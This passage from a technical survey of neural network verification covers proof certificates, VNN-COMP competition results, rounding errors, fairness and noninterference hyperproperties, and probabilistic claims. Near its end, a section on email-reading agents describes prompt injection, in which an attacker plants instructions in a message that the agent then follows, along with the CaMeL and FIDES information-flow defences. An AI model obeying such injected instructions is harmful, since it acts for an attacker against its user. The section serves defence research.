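A single split isn't always enough. The previous section used the sum |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x1 − x3|, which never exceeds 2 for inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that it never exceeds 2.5. Linear bounds limit each term to 1, for a total of 3, and assuming x1 ≥ x2 doesn't lower this total. If x2 ≥ x3 as well, the first two terms add up to x1 − x3, which is at most 1, and the total drops to 2. If x3 ≥ x2 instead, the verifier has to split once more, on the order of x1 and x3. The finished tree has six leaves, one for each order of the three inputs, far fewer than the 64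 conceivable on-off patterns of the six ReLUs.

### Proofs that another program can check

If a verifier reports only that a claim holds, readers must trust thousands of lines of code. The verifier can instead output its tree of cases as a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for such proofs. Each internal node records a split, and each leaf contains a *Farkas vector*, a list of multipliers showing that the linear constraints at that leaf have no solution.

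Their encoding turns N into five equations. Here b1 and b2 are the inputs of the two ReLUs, h1 and h2 are their outputs, y is the output of N, and a1 and a2 are the gaps between each ReLU's output and its input:

1. x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
2. x2 − x1 − b2 = 0
3. h1 + h2 − y = 0
4. h1 − b1 − a1 = 0
5. h2 − b2 − a2 = 0

A violation of the claim would need y ≥ 0.75. In the case x1 ≥ x2, the first ReLU is on, so a1 = 0, and the second is off, so h2 = 0. The Farkas vector for this leaf is (1, 0, 1, −1, 0), with one multiplier per equation. Multiplying and adding gives

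x1 − x2 + a1 + h2 − y = 0.

But x1 is at most 0.5, x2 is at least 0, a1 and h2 are 0 and y is at least 0.75, so the left side is at most −0.25. The constraints contradict each other, so this case contains no violation. The vector for the other case is (0, 1, 1, 0, −1). The complete proof consists of the split and the two vectors, which have ten entries in total. By Farkas's lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, such a vector exists whenever the constraints at a leaf have no solution.

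The checker can compute with exact fractions even if the verifier that found the vector used rounded arithmetic. If rounding had turned the −1 in the first vector into −0.99, the sum would contain the extra terms 0.01·h1 − 0.01·b1. These add at most 0.005, so the left side would still be below −0.24. A vector with a large enough error would fail the check, but no error in the vector could make a false claim pass.

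Anyone who can send inputs to a system can check a counterexample, but checking this kind of proof requires the network's weights. A regulator with access only to a company's public interface could therefore confirm a violation but could not check a proof that there are none.

Real proofs also contain lemmas. For example, if the verifier has established that a ReLU's input is at most 7 and its output is at most 5, it can lower the input's limit to 5. A Farkas vector can't express this step, because ReLU isn't linear, so the format has a separate rule for it. Each lemma carries its own vector, with one entry per equation. One benchmark network for aircraft collision avoidance has 300 ReLUs and five outputs, which makes 605 equations, so the vectors for a thousand lemmas could have 605,000 entries in total.

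Verifiers learn many lemmas that they never use. The algorithm by Isac and colleagues works backwards from each leaf. In the example above, the contradiction uses only the upper bounds of x1, a1 and h2 and the lower bounds of x2 and y. The algorithm keeps the lemmas that supplied those bounds, along with any lemmas used to derive them, and deletes the rest. Their best version also looks for smaller sets of lemmas that suffice. Depending on the benchmark, it made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, cut checking time by 30% to 88%, and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The savings over the group's earlier format are large, but even an 82% reduction makes a proof only about five and a half times smaller, which doesn't help much if the number of leaves grows exponentially.

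### Why some proofs are long

Ten separate copies of the three-input sum show how fast a tree can grow. Together they have 30 inputs and 60 ReLUs, and their total never exceeds 20. Suppose the claim is that it never exceeds 20.5. Linear bounds give 3 instead of 2 for any copy whose three inputs aren't yet in a known order, so a single such copy raises the bound on the total to at least 21. No leaf can close until the order is settled in all ten copies, so a tree that splits only on these orders needs 6^10 leaves, about 60 million.

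A much shorter proof uses six leaves per copy to show that each copy is at most 2, then adds up the ten results, for a total of sixty leaves. Some verifiers add inequalities of this kind, known as cutting planes, which link several nodes and so rule out combinations that the separate bounds allow.

No such improvement is likely to work for every network. Since checking claims about every input is coNP-complete, a certificate for every true claim would put the whole of coNP inside NP, and the two classes would be equal. If they differ, as most complexity theorists expect, every proof format, including those that nobody has invented yet, leaves some true claims with proofs that outgrow any polynomial. (A checker that can question a prover may get by with much less reading, as a later section explains.)

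### What verifiers can settle in practice

VNN-COMP, an annual competition since 2020, measures how well verifiers perform on particular networks. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each claim. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 benchmarks, which are families of related claims. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon in July 2026. In both years, the regular track contained the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for.

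| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, regular and extended tracks | 16 + 9 | 24 + 6 |
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Claims in the regular track | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Settled by the winner, α,β-CROWN | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |
| Winner's proofs | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| Winner's counterexamples | 1,082 | 1,182 |
| Second to fourth place | NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA | Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT |

α,β-CROWN runs linear bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors and adds cutting planes. In 2025, CORA was followed by NNV, nnenum and SobolBox.

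A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores 0. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample that works, or its answer counts as wrong. This puts the burden of proof on the tool that can meet it more easily. In 2026 the rule hurt a new tool called Agate, which had a bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples and finished with 955 wrong answers and a score of 0.

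Even with the penalty, a tool that answers "holds" without proof gains points on average if it is right more than 93.75% of the time, since 15 correct answers offset one mistake. The true threshold is lower, because a false "holds" is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample.

The high share of settled claims depends on which claims the organisers include. In 2025, 1,080 of the 2,699 came from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all of these and 92% of the rest. The benchmark's claims are narrower than "no rewording of this sentence changes its class". The proposers generated rewordings, converted them into points with a language model, and drew the smallest box around the points. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it.

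A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to settle claims about it. The networks in 2025 ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 claims about the largest, the image classifier VGG-16, though some of those claims allowed changes to only a single pixel. It settled only 125 of 200 claims about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The people who proposed the transformer claims had removed those that simple methods could settle. Attention layers also multiply node values together, which makes tight linear bounds harder to find.

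The first attempts to verify the 186 claims about the collision-avoidance networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, the top three tools each settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per claim.

Even when a network is trained to be easy to verify, a verifier may not settle the claim for every input. Ladner and colleagues include results for six such image classifiers. For one of them, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image to prove that changing each pixel value by up to 2 steps out of 255 could not change the label. Of 10,000 test images, it proved that 66.04% were classified correctly and robustly, and it ran out of time on another 6.58%. The true share of correctly and robustly classified images is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%.

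Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was written in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It scored 2,278.6, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the regular track. Anyone can check its 1,161 counterexamples by running the networks on them, regardless of how the code was written. Its 1,947 "holds" answers depend on the code being correct, but if it also produced proof trees, others could check those answers too. The organisers of both competitions name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal.

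### Rounding errors and false proofs

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. The claim that this sum is at most 0.6 can therefore hold on one machine and fail on another that adds in a different order.

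Rounding causes two problems. First, a verifier may compute a bound slightly too low and certify a false claim, making it unsound. Rounding each bound outwards prevents this, but it takes care, and the 2026 description of PyRAT guarantees it for ordinary processors but not for graphics processors. Second, most verifiers analyse an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds, as the previous section described. An exact proof checker solves only the first problem.

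In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found counterexamples that violated a claim on the tool's hardware but not on theirs. They published two rankings, one that accepted only exact violations and one that allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. Under the exact rule, contradictory answers could both earn points. On a benchmark of 200 claims about image classifiers, NNV got credit for 190 "holds" answers and α,β-CROWN for 29 violations, so at least 19 claims counted as both true and false. NNV, whose methods include one with only probabilistic guarantees, came first on this benchmark under the exact rule. With the tolerance, 19 of its answers became errors and NNV scored 0.

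The SoundnessBench benchmark had the same problem. The α,β-CROWN team built its 50 claims to be false, with counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. NeuralSAT answered "holds" for 12 of the claims and CORA for 18. Both tools earned points for these answers under the exact rule but lost 150 points per answer under the tolerant rule. The benchmark comes from a competitor of both tools, and Kaulen and colleagues describe a "holds" answer on it as a likely bug, so it would be better to check the counterexamples in exact arithmetic.

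The organisers changed the rule for 2026. The input of a counterexample must now satisfy the claim's conditions exactly, and a fixed version of the reference software recomputes the output. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that answered "holds". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs very close to the boundary can still fall on different sides of it depending on the software. That year's main error table lists 94 errors for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, but doesn't separate false proofs from counterexamples that failed the check.

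Building a margin into the claim avoids most of these disputes. For example, a proof in exact arithmetic that N ≤ 0.74 also supports N ≤ 0.75 on any machine whose total rounding error stays below 0.01.

### What a failed attack is worth

Most networks in use are too large for a verifier, and the usual evidence for their robustness is that attacks failed. A common attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the error and pulls it back into the allowed set whenever it leaves. A failed attack is stronger evidence the more often that attack succeeds when a counterexample exists.

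That rate is known exactly for the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP 2026, because α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 claims, finding 418 true and 662 false. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, ran projected gradient descent and found counterexamples to all 662 false claims, so every claim it failed to refute was true. SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and combines sampling with general-purpose optimisation, found counterexamples to 203. Of the 877 claims it failed to refute, 459 (52%) were false.

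Because SuperSimple doesn't split cases, its results also show how much harder it is to find proofs than counterexamples. On the same benchmark, it proved only 161 of the 418 true claims. On a set of 200 claims about larger image classifiers, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proved none of the 127 claims that α,β-CROWN proved. The proposers had already removed the claims that basic linear bounds could prove, so the contrast is sharper than it would be on a random sample.

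Marro and Lombardi's dataset UG100 compares the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example that attacks find with the true distance to the decision boundary. Attacks can overestimate the true distance but not underestimate it, because every adversarial example they find is real. On small networks, seven attacks overestimated it by 2.04% to 4.65%. For the pair (0.4, 0.1) in the example network, the true distance is 0.025. An attack that overestimated this by 4% would report 0.026, and anyone who took that number as a guarantee would be wrong about changes between 0.025 and 0.026. Dividing the reported distance by 1.0465 gives a more cautious estimate of 0.0248, which is below the true distance in this case.

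This correction assumes that attacks perform as well on the network being tested as they did on the networks in UG100. The assumption is hard to test on large networks, where it matters most, because measuring the error requires the exact distance, and exact methods work only on small networks. It also fails for networks built to defeat attacks. In 2025, CORA found none of the 50 hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench, and NeuralSAT found 30. A developer who trains a network against a known attack may unintentionally produce a similar effect, where the attack fails but counterexamples remain. Random sampling avoids this weakness, but it supports a different claim, about most inputs, which a later section covers with its own kind of evidence.

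## Claims that compare several inputs: noninterference, fairness and monotonicity

Some safety claims concern how a system's output changes when its input changes. A risk score should not fall when a risk factor rises, and a credit model should not reject an applicant because of her sex. Each claim compares two runs of the system, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs.

Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements *hyperproperties* in a 2010 article. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its runs, so whether a run is acceptable can depend on the system's other runs. If two runs are always enough to show a violation, the requirement is a *2-safety* property.

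The example network N(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2| violates two such requirements:

- Suppose the output must never fall when x1 rises (*monotonicity* in x1). N(0, 0.25) = 0.25 and N(0.25, 0.25) = 0, so raising x1 lowers the output.
- Suppose x2 is secret and must not affect the output (*noninterference*). N(0.5, 0) = 0.5 and N(0.5, 0.5) = 0, so anyone who knows that x1 = 0.5 can work out x2 from the output.

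No single run can show that a network violates noninterference or monotonicity, because a constant network could have produced the same run, and constant networks satisfy both requirements. For example, the run that maps (0, 0.25) to 0.25 could have come from a network that outputs 0.25 for every input.

An auditor who has only the log of a deployed credit model may be unable to find a violation, because even a million logged decisions may not include two applicants who differ only in sex. Being able to rerun the model with one entry changed would let the auditor test any applicant.

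### Definitions

Every claim in the table starts with ∀x ∀x′, where x and x′ are inputs to the same network.

| Claim | If the inputs satisfy this condition | the outputs must satisfy this one |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | x and x′ agree on every public input | N(x) = N(x′) |
| Monotonicity in input i | x′ is x with input i raised or unchanged | N(x′) ≥ N(x) |
| Counterfactual fairness | x′ is x with the protected attribute swapped | same label |
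| Individual fairness | x and x′ differ by at most δi in each input i | same label |
| Global robustness (labels) | x and x′ differ by at most ε in every input | same label |
| Global robustness (outputs) | x and x′ differ by at most ε in every input | N(x) and N(x′) differ by at most δ |

Counterfactual fairness is defined here as Wurm defines it, by swapping the protected attribute and leaving everything else unchanged. This is simpler than the original definition by Kusner and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2017 and used a causal model in which changing a person's race could also change their income or address.

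The definition of individual fairness comes from *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022). The tolerances δi determine which applicants count as similar. If δi is 0 for every input except sex, the claim is that changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision. A positive δi for income extends the claim to applicants whose incomes differ slightly. Global robustness is the case where all the tolerances are equal.

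*Inversion resistance* is a privacy requirement that limits what an output reveals about the input. Wurm's decision problem is whether all allowed inputs with an output in a given set B lie within δ of each other. If they do, anyone who learns that the output is in B knows the input to within δ. The network resists inversion if two of these inputs are more than δ apart, so resistance is an ∃ claim, and one such pair proves it.

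That is a weak requirement. The example network outputs 0.5 at only two points, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). These differ by 0.5 in each coordinate, which is as far apart as two inputs can be, so N counts as resistant for every δ below 0.5. Yet an observer who sees 0.5 has only two candidates left. The definition measures how far apart the candidates are, not how many there are. Wurm also warns that a network can be resistant in this sense and still leak information on the inputs that occur in practice.

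### Two copies of one network

A verifier for ordinary universal claims can check a 2-safety claim if it receives two copies of the network joined into one. Program verification has long used this method, called *self-composition*. Khedr and Shoukry build the *product network* by placing each weight matrix twice on the diagonal of a larger matrix, with zeros elsewhere, so that the copies don't interact. A last layer then compares their outputs. For noninterference the copies share their public inputs, and the product of the example network is

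D(x1, x2, x2′) = | |x1 − x2| − |x1 − x2′| |.

The claim becomes "D ≤ 0 for every x1, x2 and x2′", an ordinary claim about one network with three inputs. The counterexample (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives D = 0.5. The copies use two ReLUs each, and the outer absolute value uses two more, arranged as in the example network.

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, give a general method that uses two small auxiliary networks. The first maps a box of unconstrained numbers to exactly the pairs of inputs that the claim compares, and the second outputs at least 0 exactly when the results are acceptable. For monotonicity, for example, the first network produces ordered pairs by taking two numbers and returning their minimum and maximum, which ReLUs can compute. The combined network satisfies an ordinary universal claim exactly when the original network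 satisfies the hyperproperty.

Their definition of monotonicity needs a correction because, as printed, it orders the two values of input i but lets all the other inputs differ freely between the copies. Two inputs with the same value of input i would then have to give the same output, so only a network that ignores every other input could satisfy the definition. Requiring the other inputs to be equal in both copies fixes this. Boetius and Leue leave experiments to future work and name α,β-CROWN, which later won the verification competitions described in the previous section, as a promising verifier.

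Doubling the network doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of conceivable on-off patterns. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, the number would rise from 2^300 to 2^600. Simple bounds also become much weaker, because they treat the copies as unrelated. Suppose the claim is that changing each input of N by at most 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.02. Even perfect bounds for each copy show only that both outputs lie between 0 and 0.5, which allows a difference of 0.5.

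Tracking the difference between the copies gives a much better bound. Let Δ be the difference between the two values of x1 − x2, which lies between −0.02 and 0.02. A ReLU never changes its output by more than its input changes, and it never moves it in the opposite direction. The differences between the copies at the two ReLUs are therefore at most

0.5Δ + 0.01 and −0.5Δ + 0.01.

Adding these cancels Δ and leaves 0.02, which proves the claim in one pass. By symmetry the difference is also at least −0.02.

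Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine relaxations of this kind with branch and bound in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. Their tool, SABRE, splits on the sign of a difference between copies, whereas earlier tools split on whether a single ReLU is on. The sign doesn't determine which ReLUs are on, so the method may fail to decide a claim. They report that SABRE solved more problems in less time than splitting on single ReLUs did, in a test on 817 problems including ones on the collision-avoidance networks and several sets of image classifiers.

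### Why these claims are coNP-complete

The quantifiers ∀x ∀x′ form one block, so the argument that ordinary universal claims are in coNP also applies to the product network. The claims in the table are therefore in coNP for ReLU networks.

For hardness, Wurm reuses his network M, which counts how many of the m clauses of a 3SAT formula an assignment satisfies. He adds one node:

g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)).

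If the formula is unsatisfiable, M never exceeds m − 1 and g is 0 everywhere. If it is satisfiable, g is 1 at a satisfying assignment and 0 at the point where every input is ½.

Wurm proves that noninterference is hard to check by making every input secret. Noninterference then requires the output to be the same for all inputs, so it holds exactly when g is constant, which happens exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

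The reduction for monotonicity adds an input t between 0 and 1 and makes the output ReLU(g − t). The formula (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) is satisfied at (1, 0, 0), where g = 1 and the output is 1 − t. Raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, which violates monotonicity in t. Wherever g has a value v above 0, the output falls from v at t = 0 to 0 at t = v. For an unsatisfiable formula, g is always 0, so the output is 0 for every t and monotonicity in t holds.

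A similar construction, in which the protected attribute t swaps with 1 − t, shows that counterfactual fairness is coNP-complete. Inversion is also coNP-complete, but its hardness proof relies on cases where no input gives an output in B, so there is no output to learn from. Wurm leaves open whether the problem stays hard when some input does reach B. He had already proved the monotonicity result for ReLU networks in a 2025 paper on rules extracted from networks. In practice, existing verifiers can check monotonicity and fairness once someone has written the code that duplicates the network and ties the inputs together.

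### Exact claims and trained networks

A trained network almost never satisfies exact noninterference. Wurm notes that if the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will depend on it at least slightly. Adding one millionth of the secret to the output violates noninterference, even if nobody could exploit such a small difference.

Allowing a tolerance δ solves this problem. The relaxed claim is that N(x) and N(x′) differ by at most δ whenever x and x′ agree on the public inputs. It has the same quantifier prefix as the exact claim and a linear condition, so it is still in coNP. Setting δ = 0 gives the exact claim, so the relaxed claim is just as hard.

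Claims about labels fail for another reason. If a classifier gives different labels to two points in a box of inputs, then a walk along the straight line between them in steps shorter than ε must include two consecutive points with different labels. Those two points refute global robustness. So on a connected set of inputs, only classifiers that give every input the same label are globally robust in this sense. The example classifier, which labels a pair "far apart" when N ≥ 0.25, gives different labels to (0.25, 0) and (0.249, 0), and for any smaller ε there is a closer pair with different labels.

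Bounding the change in the output instead of the label avoids violations where the label changes. Leino and colleagues (2021) instead add an extra label for inputs too close to a boundary. Khedr and Shoukry divide the inputs by their categorical features, such as occupation, and check each part separately, but a violation remains wherever the label changes within a part.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, exempt inputs that the classifier is unsure about. Their claim is:

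∀x ∀x′: x and x′ are close ∧ confidence(x) > κ → x and x′ get the same label.

Confidence here is the largest probability that the network assigns to any label. Suppose the example classifier assigns "far apart" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−20(N − 0.25))). Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when N is more than about 0.055 from the boundary at 0.25. A change of ε in each input moves N by at most 2ε, so the claim holds at κ = 0.75 for every ε up to about 0.027. For ε = 0.03, the inputs (0.406, 0.1) and (0.376, 0.13) are a counterexample, because the classifier labels the first "far apart" with confidence above 0.75 and the second "close".

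The guarantee depends on the scale of the network's confidence scores. Replacing the 20 in the formula with 1 leaves every label the same but keeps the confidence from rising above 0.57. The claim then holds at κ = 0.75 for any ε, because no input meets its condition. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can pass vacuously. Readers of such a certificate should therefore check what share of real inputs exceeds the threshold.

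### Experiments on small networks

Athavale and colleagues checked product networks with the verifier Marabou, which accepts only piecewise linear functions, so they approximated the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, with 35 straight segments and a maximum. With two labels, the segments are the only source of error. With three labels, the approximate confidence can be about 0.17 too low, and with ten the bound on the error reaches 0.5. The soundness proof requires an approximate confidence above 0.5, so with ten labels it covers only inputs for which the network's largest output, before the softmax, exceeds the second largest by more than about 2.2.

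They trained four networks of up to 50 neurons on data about credit risk, income, reoffending and law school. For fairness, the results were:

| Data | Sensitive attribute | Threshold κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 seconds |
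| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 minutes |

On the COMPAS network, the proof took about 400 times as long as finding the counterexample at the next lower threshold. Because of the softmax error, the counterexamples may be false alarms at the stated threshold. When run on one of them, the network had a true confidence of 0.969. Fairness therefore fails for thresholds below 0.969, holds above 0.999, and remains undecided in between.

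The global robustness results are less impressive than they look. Athavale and colleagues proved the income and law school networks robust for confidence thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less. But a network with two labels always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so a threshold just above that exempts almost no inputs from the robustness requirement, and a network that passes has hardly any decision boundary in its numerical inputs. The income network's accuracy was 77%, and about three quarters of the people in its data set belong to the larger class, so always predicting that class would score nearly as well.

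They also describe the German Credit network as robust "for all input distances" at a confidence of at least 0.75. Taken literally, this claim compares each confident input with every other input, so a single confident input would force the network to give every input the same label. The verifier found counterexamples at lower thresholds, so the network gives both labels. If the claim is literally true, no input exceeds the threshold and the claim is vacuous.

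Khedr and Shoukry used their own verifier, PeregriNN, on networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons. They divided the inputs into parts, one for each combination of categorical features, and counted the parts without a counterexample. They also trained networks with a penalty for unfairness. These are the results for people who differ only in the sensitive attribute:

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty | Parts proved fair, ordinary training | Parts proved fair, with penalty |
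|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 84.55% | 82.33% | 1.77% | 97.86% |
| German Credit | 75.30% | 72.66% | 14.81% | 92.59% |
| COMPAS | 68.30% | 65.08% | 47.22% | 100% |
| Law school | 87.60% | 84.90% | 34.16% | 70.10% |

The penalty is an upper bound on how much the network's output can differ between any two inputs, not just similar ones. The bound can reach 0 only if the network is constant, so a heavy penalty pushes the network towards giving everyone the same answer. On the German data, the heaviest penalty made every part provably fair, but accuracy was 66%, compared with 74% under the lightest penalty.

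Their comparison of local and global fairness shows that checks around known inputs can reveal little about global fairness. With a tolerance of 0.02 on the income data, the verifier proved fairness around 89% of the training points but in only 7% of the parts. They do not report running times.

Newer verifiers handle larger networks. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, push both copies through the network in step and track the difference between them. They report results for networks with a layer of 500 ReLUs, with six layers of 50, and with up to 561 inputs. They say the earlier limit was 15 ReLUs, although the 2024 paper describes networks of up to 50 neurons. Their benchmarks include a particle classifier from CERN and a network that recognises human activity from wearable sensors.

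The 2026 paper also weakens the claim by applying it only when *both* inputs have a confidence above κ. In the example with κ = 0.75, confident "close" and confident "far apart" pairs have outputs at least 0.11 apart, so the weaker claim holds for ε up to about 0.055, twice the limit for the original. The weaker claim still allows an attacker to turn a confident "far apart" into an unsure "close", which is acceptable if a person reviews every unsure decision but not if the system acts on them. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) adapts the original, one-sided definition to networks of logic gates with binary inputs.

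### Comparing two sets of outputs

A privacy audit may compare two groups of inputs rather than two individual inputs. Wurm's *output indistinguishability* says that every output from a group A1 has a close match among the outputs from a group A2, and vice versa:

∀x in A1 ∃x′ in A2: N(x) and N(x′) differ by at most δ.

In the example network, let A1 contain the pairs with x2 = 0 and A2 the pairs with x2 = 0.5. The outputs are x1 for the first group and 0.5 − x1 for the second. Both groups produce every value from 0 to 0.5, so the claim holds even for δ = 0. Each input in A1 matches the input in A2 that has 0.5 − x1 in place of x1. Noninterference fails badly for the same secret, as the pair (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) showed. The two claims protect against different observers. Someone who sees only the output can't be certain of x2, but someone who also knows x1 can often calculate it.

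Wurm's statement that no adversary who sees only the output can then separate the groups by more than δ is too strong, because the property compares which outputs are possible, not how often they occur. If x1 is usually close to 0.5, outputs close to 0.5 usually come from the first group, and an observer who guesses accordingly will usually be right. Ruling this out requires a claim about proportions. Demographic parity is also a claim of this kind, since it requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups.

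The claim has the prefix ∀∃ and lies in Π2P. Wurm conjectures that it is complete for that class, but no one has proved it hard. The obstacle is that x′ ranges over real numbers. In the networks built from 3SAT formulas, the ∃ side can set an input to ½, which makes a variable neither true nor false. This is not possible in a logical formula. As with any ∀∃ claim, refuting it takes one challenge and a proof that the challenge has no match. For example, if A2 contains only pairs with x1 ≤ 0.25, the challenge (0, 0) in A1 has no match within 0.2, because every output from A2 is at least 0.25.

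Wurm asks whether some requirement between exact noninterference and output indistinguishability is both meaningful for trained networks and no harder than coNP. Noninterference with a tolerance δ seems to qualify. It is in coNP, and it implies output indistinguishability when the groups differ only in the secret, because each input x can be matched with the same input with the other secret. It is stricter than output indistinguishability, though, and the example network satisfies it only for δ ≥ 0.5.

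### Guarantees by construction

Developers can choose a design that guarantees monotonicity instead of checking a trained network for it. If every weight on every path from input i to the output is nonnegative, raising that input can never lower the output, because ReLUs and weighted sums with nonnegative weights preserve order. Checking the signs takes one pass through the weights. The example network fails this test because its second ReLU gives x1 a weight of −1.

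Forbidding negative weights also rules out some monotone functions. The clause gadget ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level, so it is monotone despite its negative weight. No ReLU network without negative weights can compute it, because such networks compute only convex functions, which cannot level off after rising. To enforce monotonicity, robustness and fairness less restrictively, *SMiLE* (2025) pairs a large network with two much smaller ones that bound its internal values from below and above.

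Robustness can also come from a check on each output. In the example, changing each input by at most ε changes N by at most 2ε. A classifier that answers only when N is more than 2ε away from 0.25, and otherwise returns "unsure", never gives two nearby inputs opposite labels. The guarantee depends on the factor 2, a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast the output can change. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that attackers could exploit earlier implementations of such checks. One reason is that power iteration, a common way to estimate these constants, can return a value that is too low. Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that its certificates are correct.

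The simplest way to satisfy exact noninterference is to leave the secret out of the network's input. Leaving out a protected attribute likewise satisfies the version of counterfactual fairness that only swaps that attribute. Khedr and Shoukry point out that this doesn't end discrimination, since other inputs often predict the missing attribute.

### Information-flow control around agents

A language-model agent that answers email has to read text from strangers. An attacker may write instructions into a message and get the agent to follow them, which is known as prompt injection. A form of noninterference would rule this out. The user's request plays the role of the public input, the strangers' text plays the role of the secret, and the output is the list of actions the agent takes, such as sending a file. Current verifiers can't prove this property for a large language model, but two designs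 from 2025 enforce parts of it in ordinary software around the model.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models. One receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a program to carry out the request. The other extracts values such as dates or addresses from the untrusted text but can't take actions. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before every action.

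*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets a planning model choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as confidential or public. It can store untrusted results in variables that the planning model refers to without reading, and it blocks actions whose labels break the policy.

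An email can't add steps to a CaMeL program written before the email is read, but it can change the values the program uses. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in the latest message, the author of that message chooses the address. Full noninterference would forbid this task. The policy has to specify when such a value is acceptable, for example only if the address is already in the user's contacts, so the guarantee depends on how good the policy is.

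These systems monitor one run at a time, and no single run violates noninterference. They therefore forbid restricted actions from depending on untrusted data, a stricter rule that a single run can break. If every run obeys this rule, untrusted text can't influence those actions. The rule also blocks some harmless actions, such as one that uses an untrusted number multiplied by zero. To be reliable, the labels must also cover choices, because a program that uses an untrusted value to choose between two trusted messages reveals that value. A reviewer can check all this by reading the interpreter and the policy, without the model's weights.

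## Replacing "every input" with a probability

For most large systems nobody can prove a claim about every input, and often the claim is false anyway because a few inputs do fail. A weaker claim limits how often failures occur:

For a random input x from the distribution D, the probability of a violation is at most ε.

For the example network N(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|, let D choose both inputs uniformly between 0 and 0.5. The claim "N is at most 0.45" does not hold for every input, since N(0.5, 0) = 0.5. The violations fill two corner triangles of the input square with a total area of 0.0025, out of 0.25 for the whole square, so a random pair violates the claim with probability 1%. In general, N exceeds a threshold t with probability (1 − 2t)². The relaxed claim is therefore true for ε = 0.01 and false for ε = 0.005, and the counterexample (0.5, 0) does not affect either result. A tester who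 tries 100 random pairs sees no violation with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

### Counting violations

If the inputs come from a finite grid and D is uniform, the failure probability is the number of bad inputs divided by the total number of inputs. Counting problems of this kind belong to a class called #P ("sharp P"). A function is in #P if, for some polynomial-time checking machine M, its value on a question q is the number of strings w, called certificates, with M(q, w) = 1. The corresponding NP question is whether that number is above zero, so counting the certificates also answers it.

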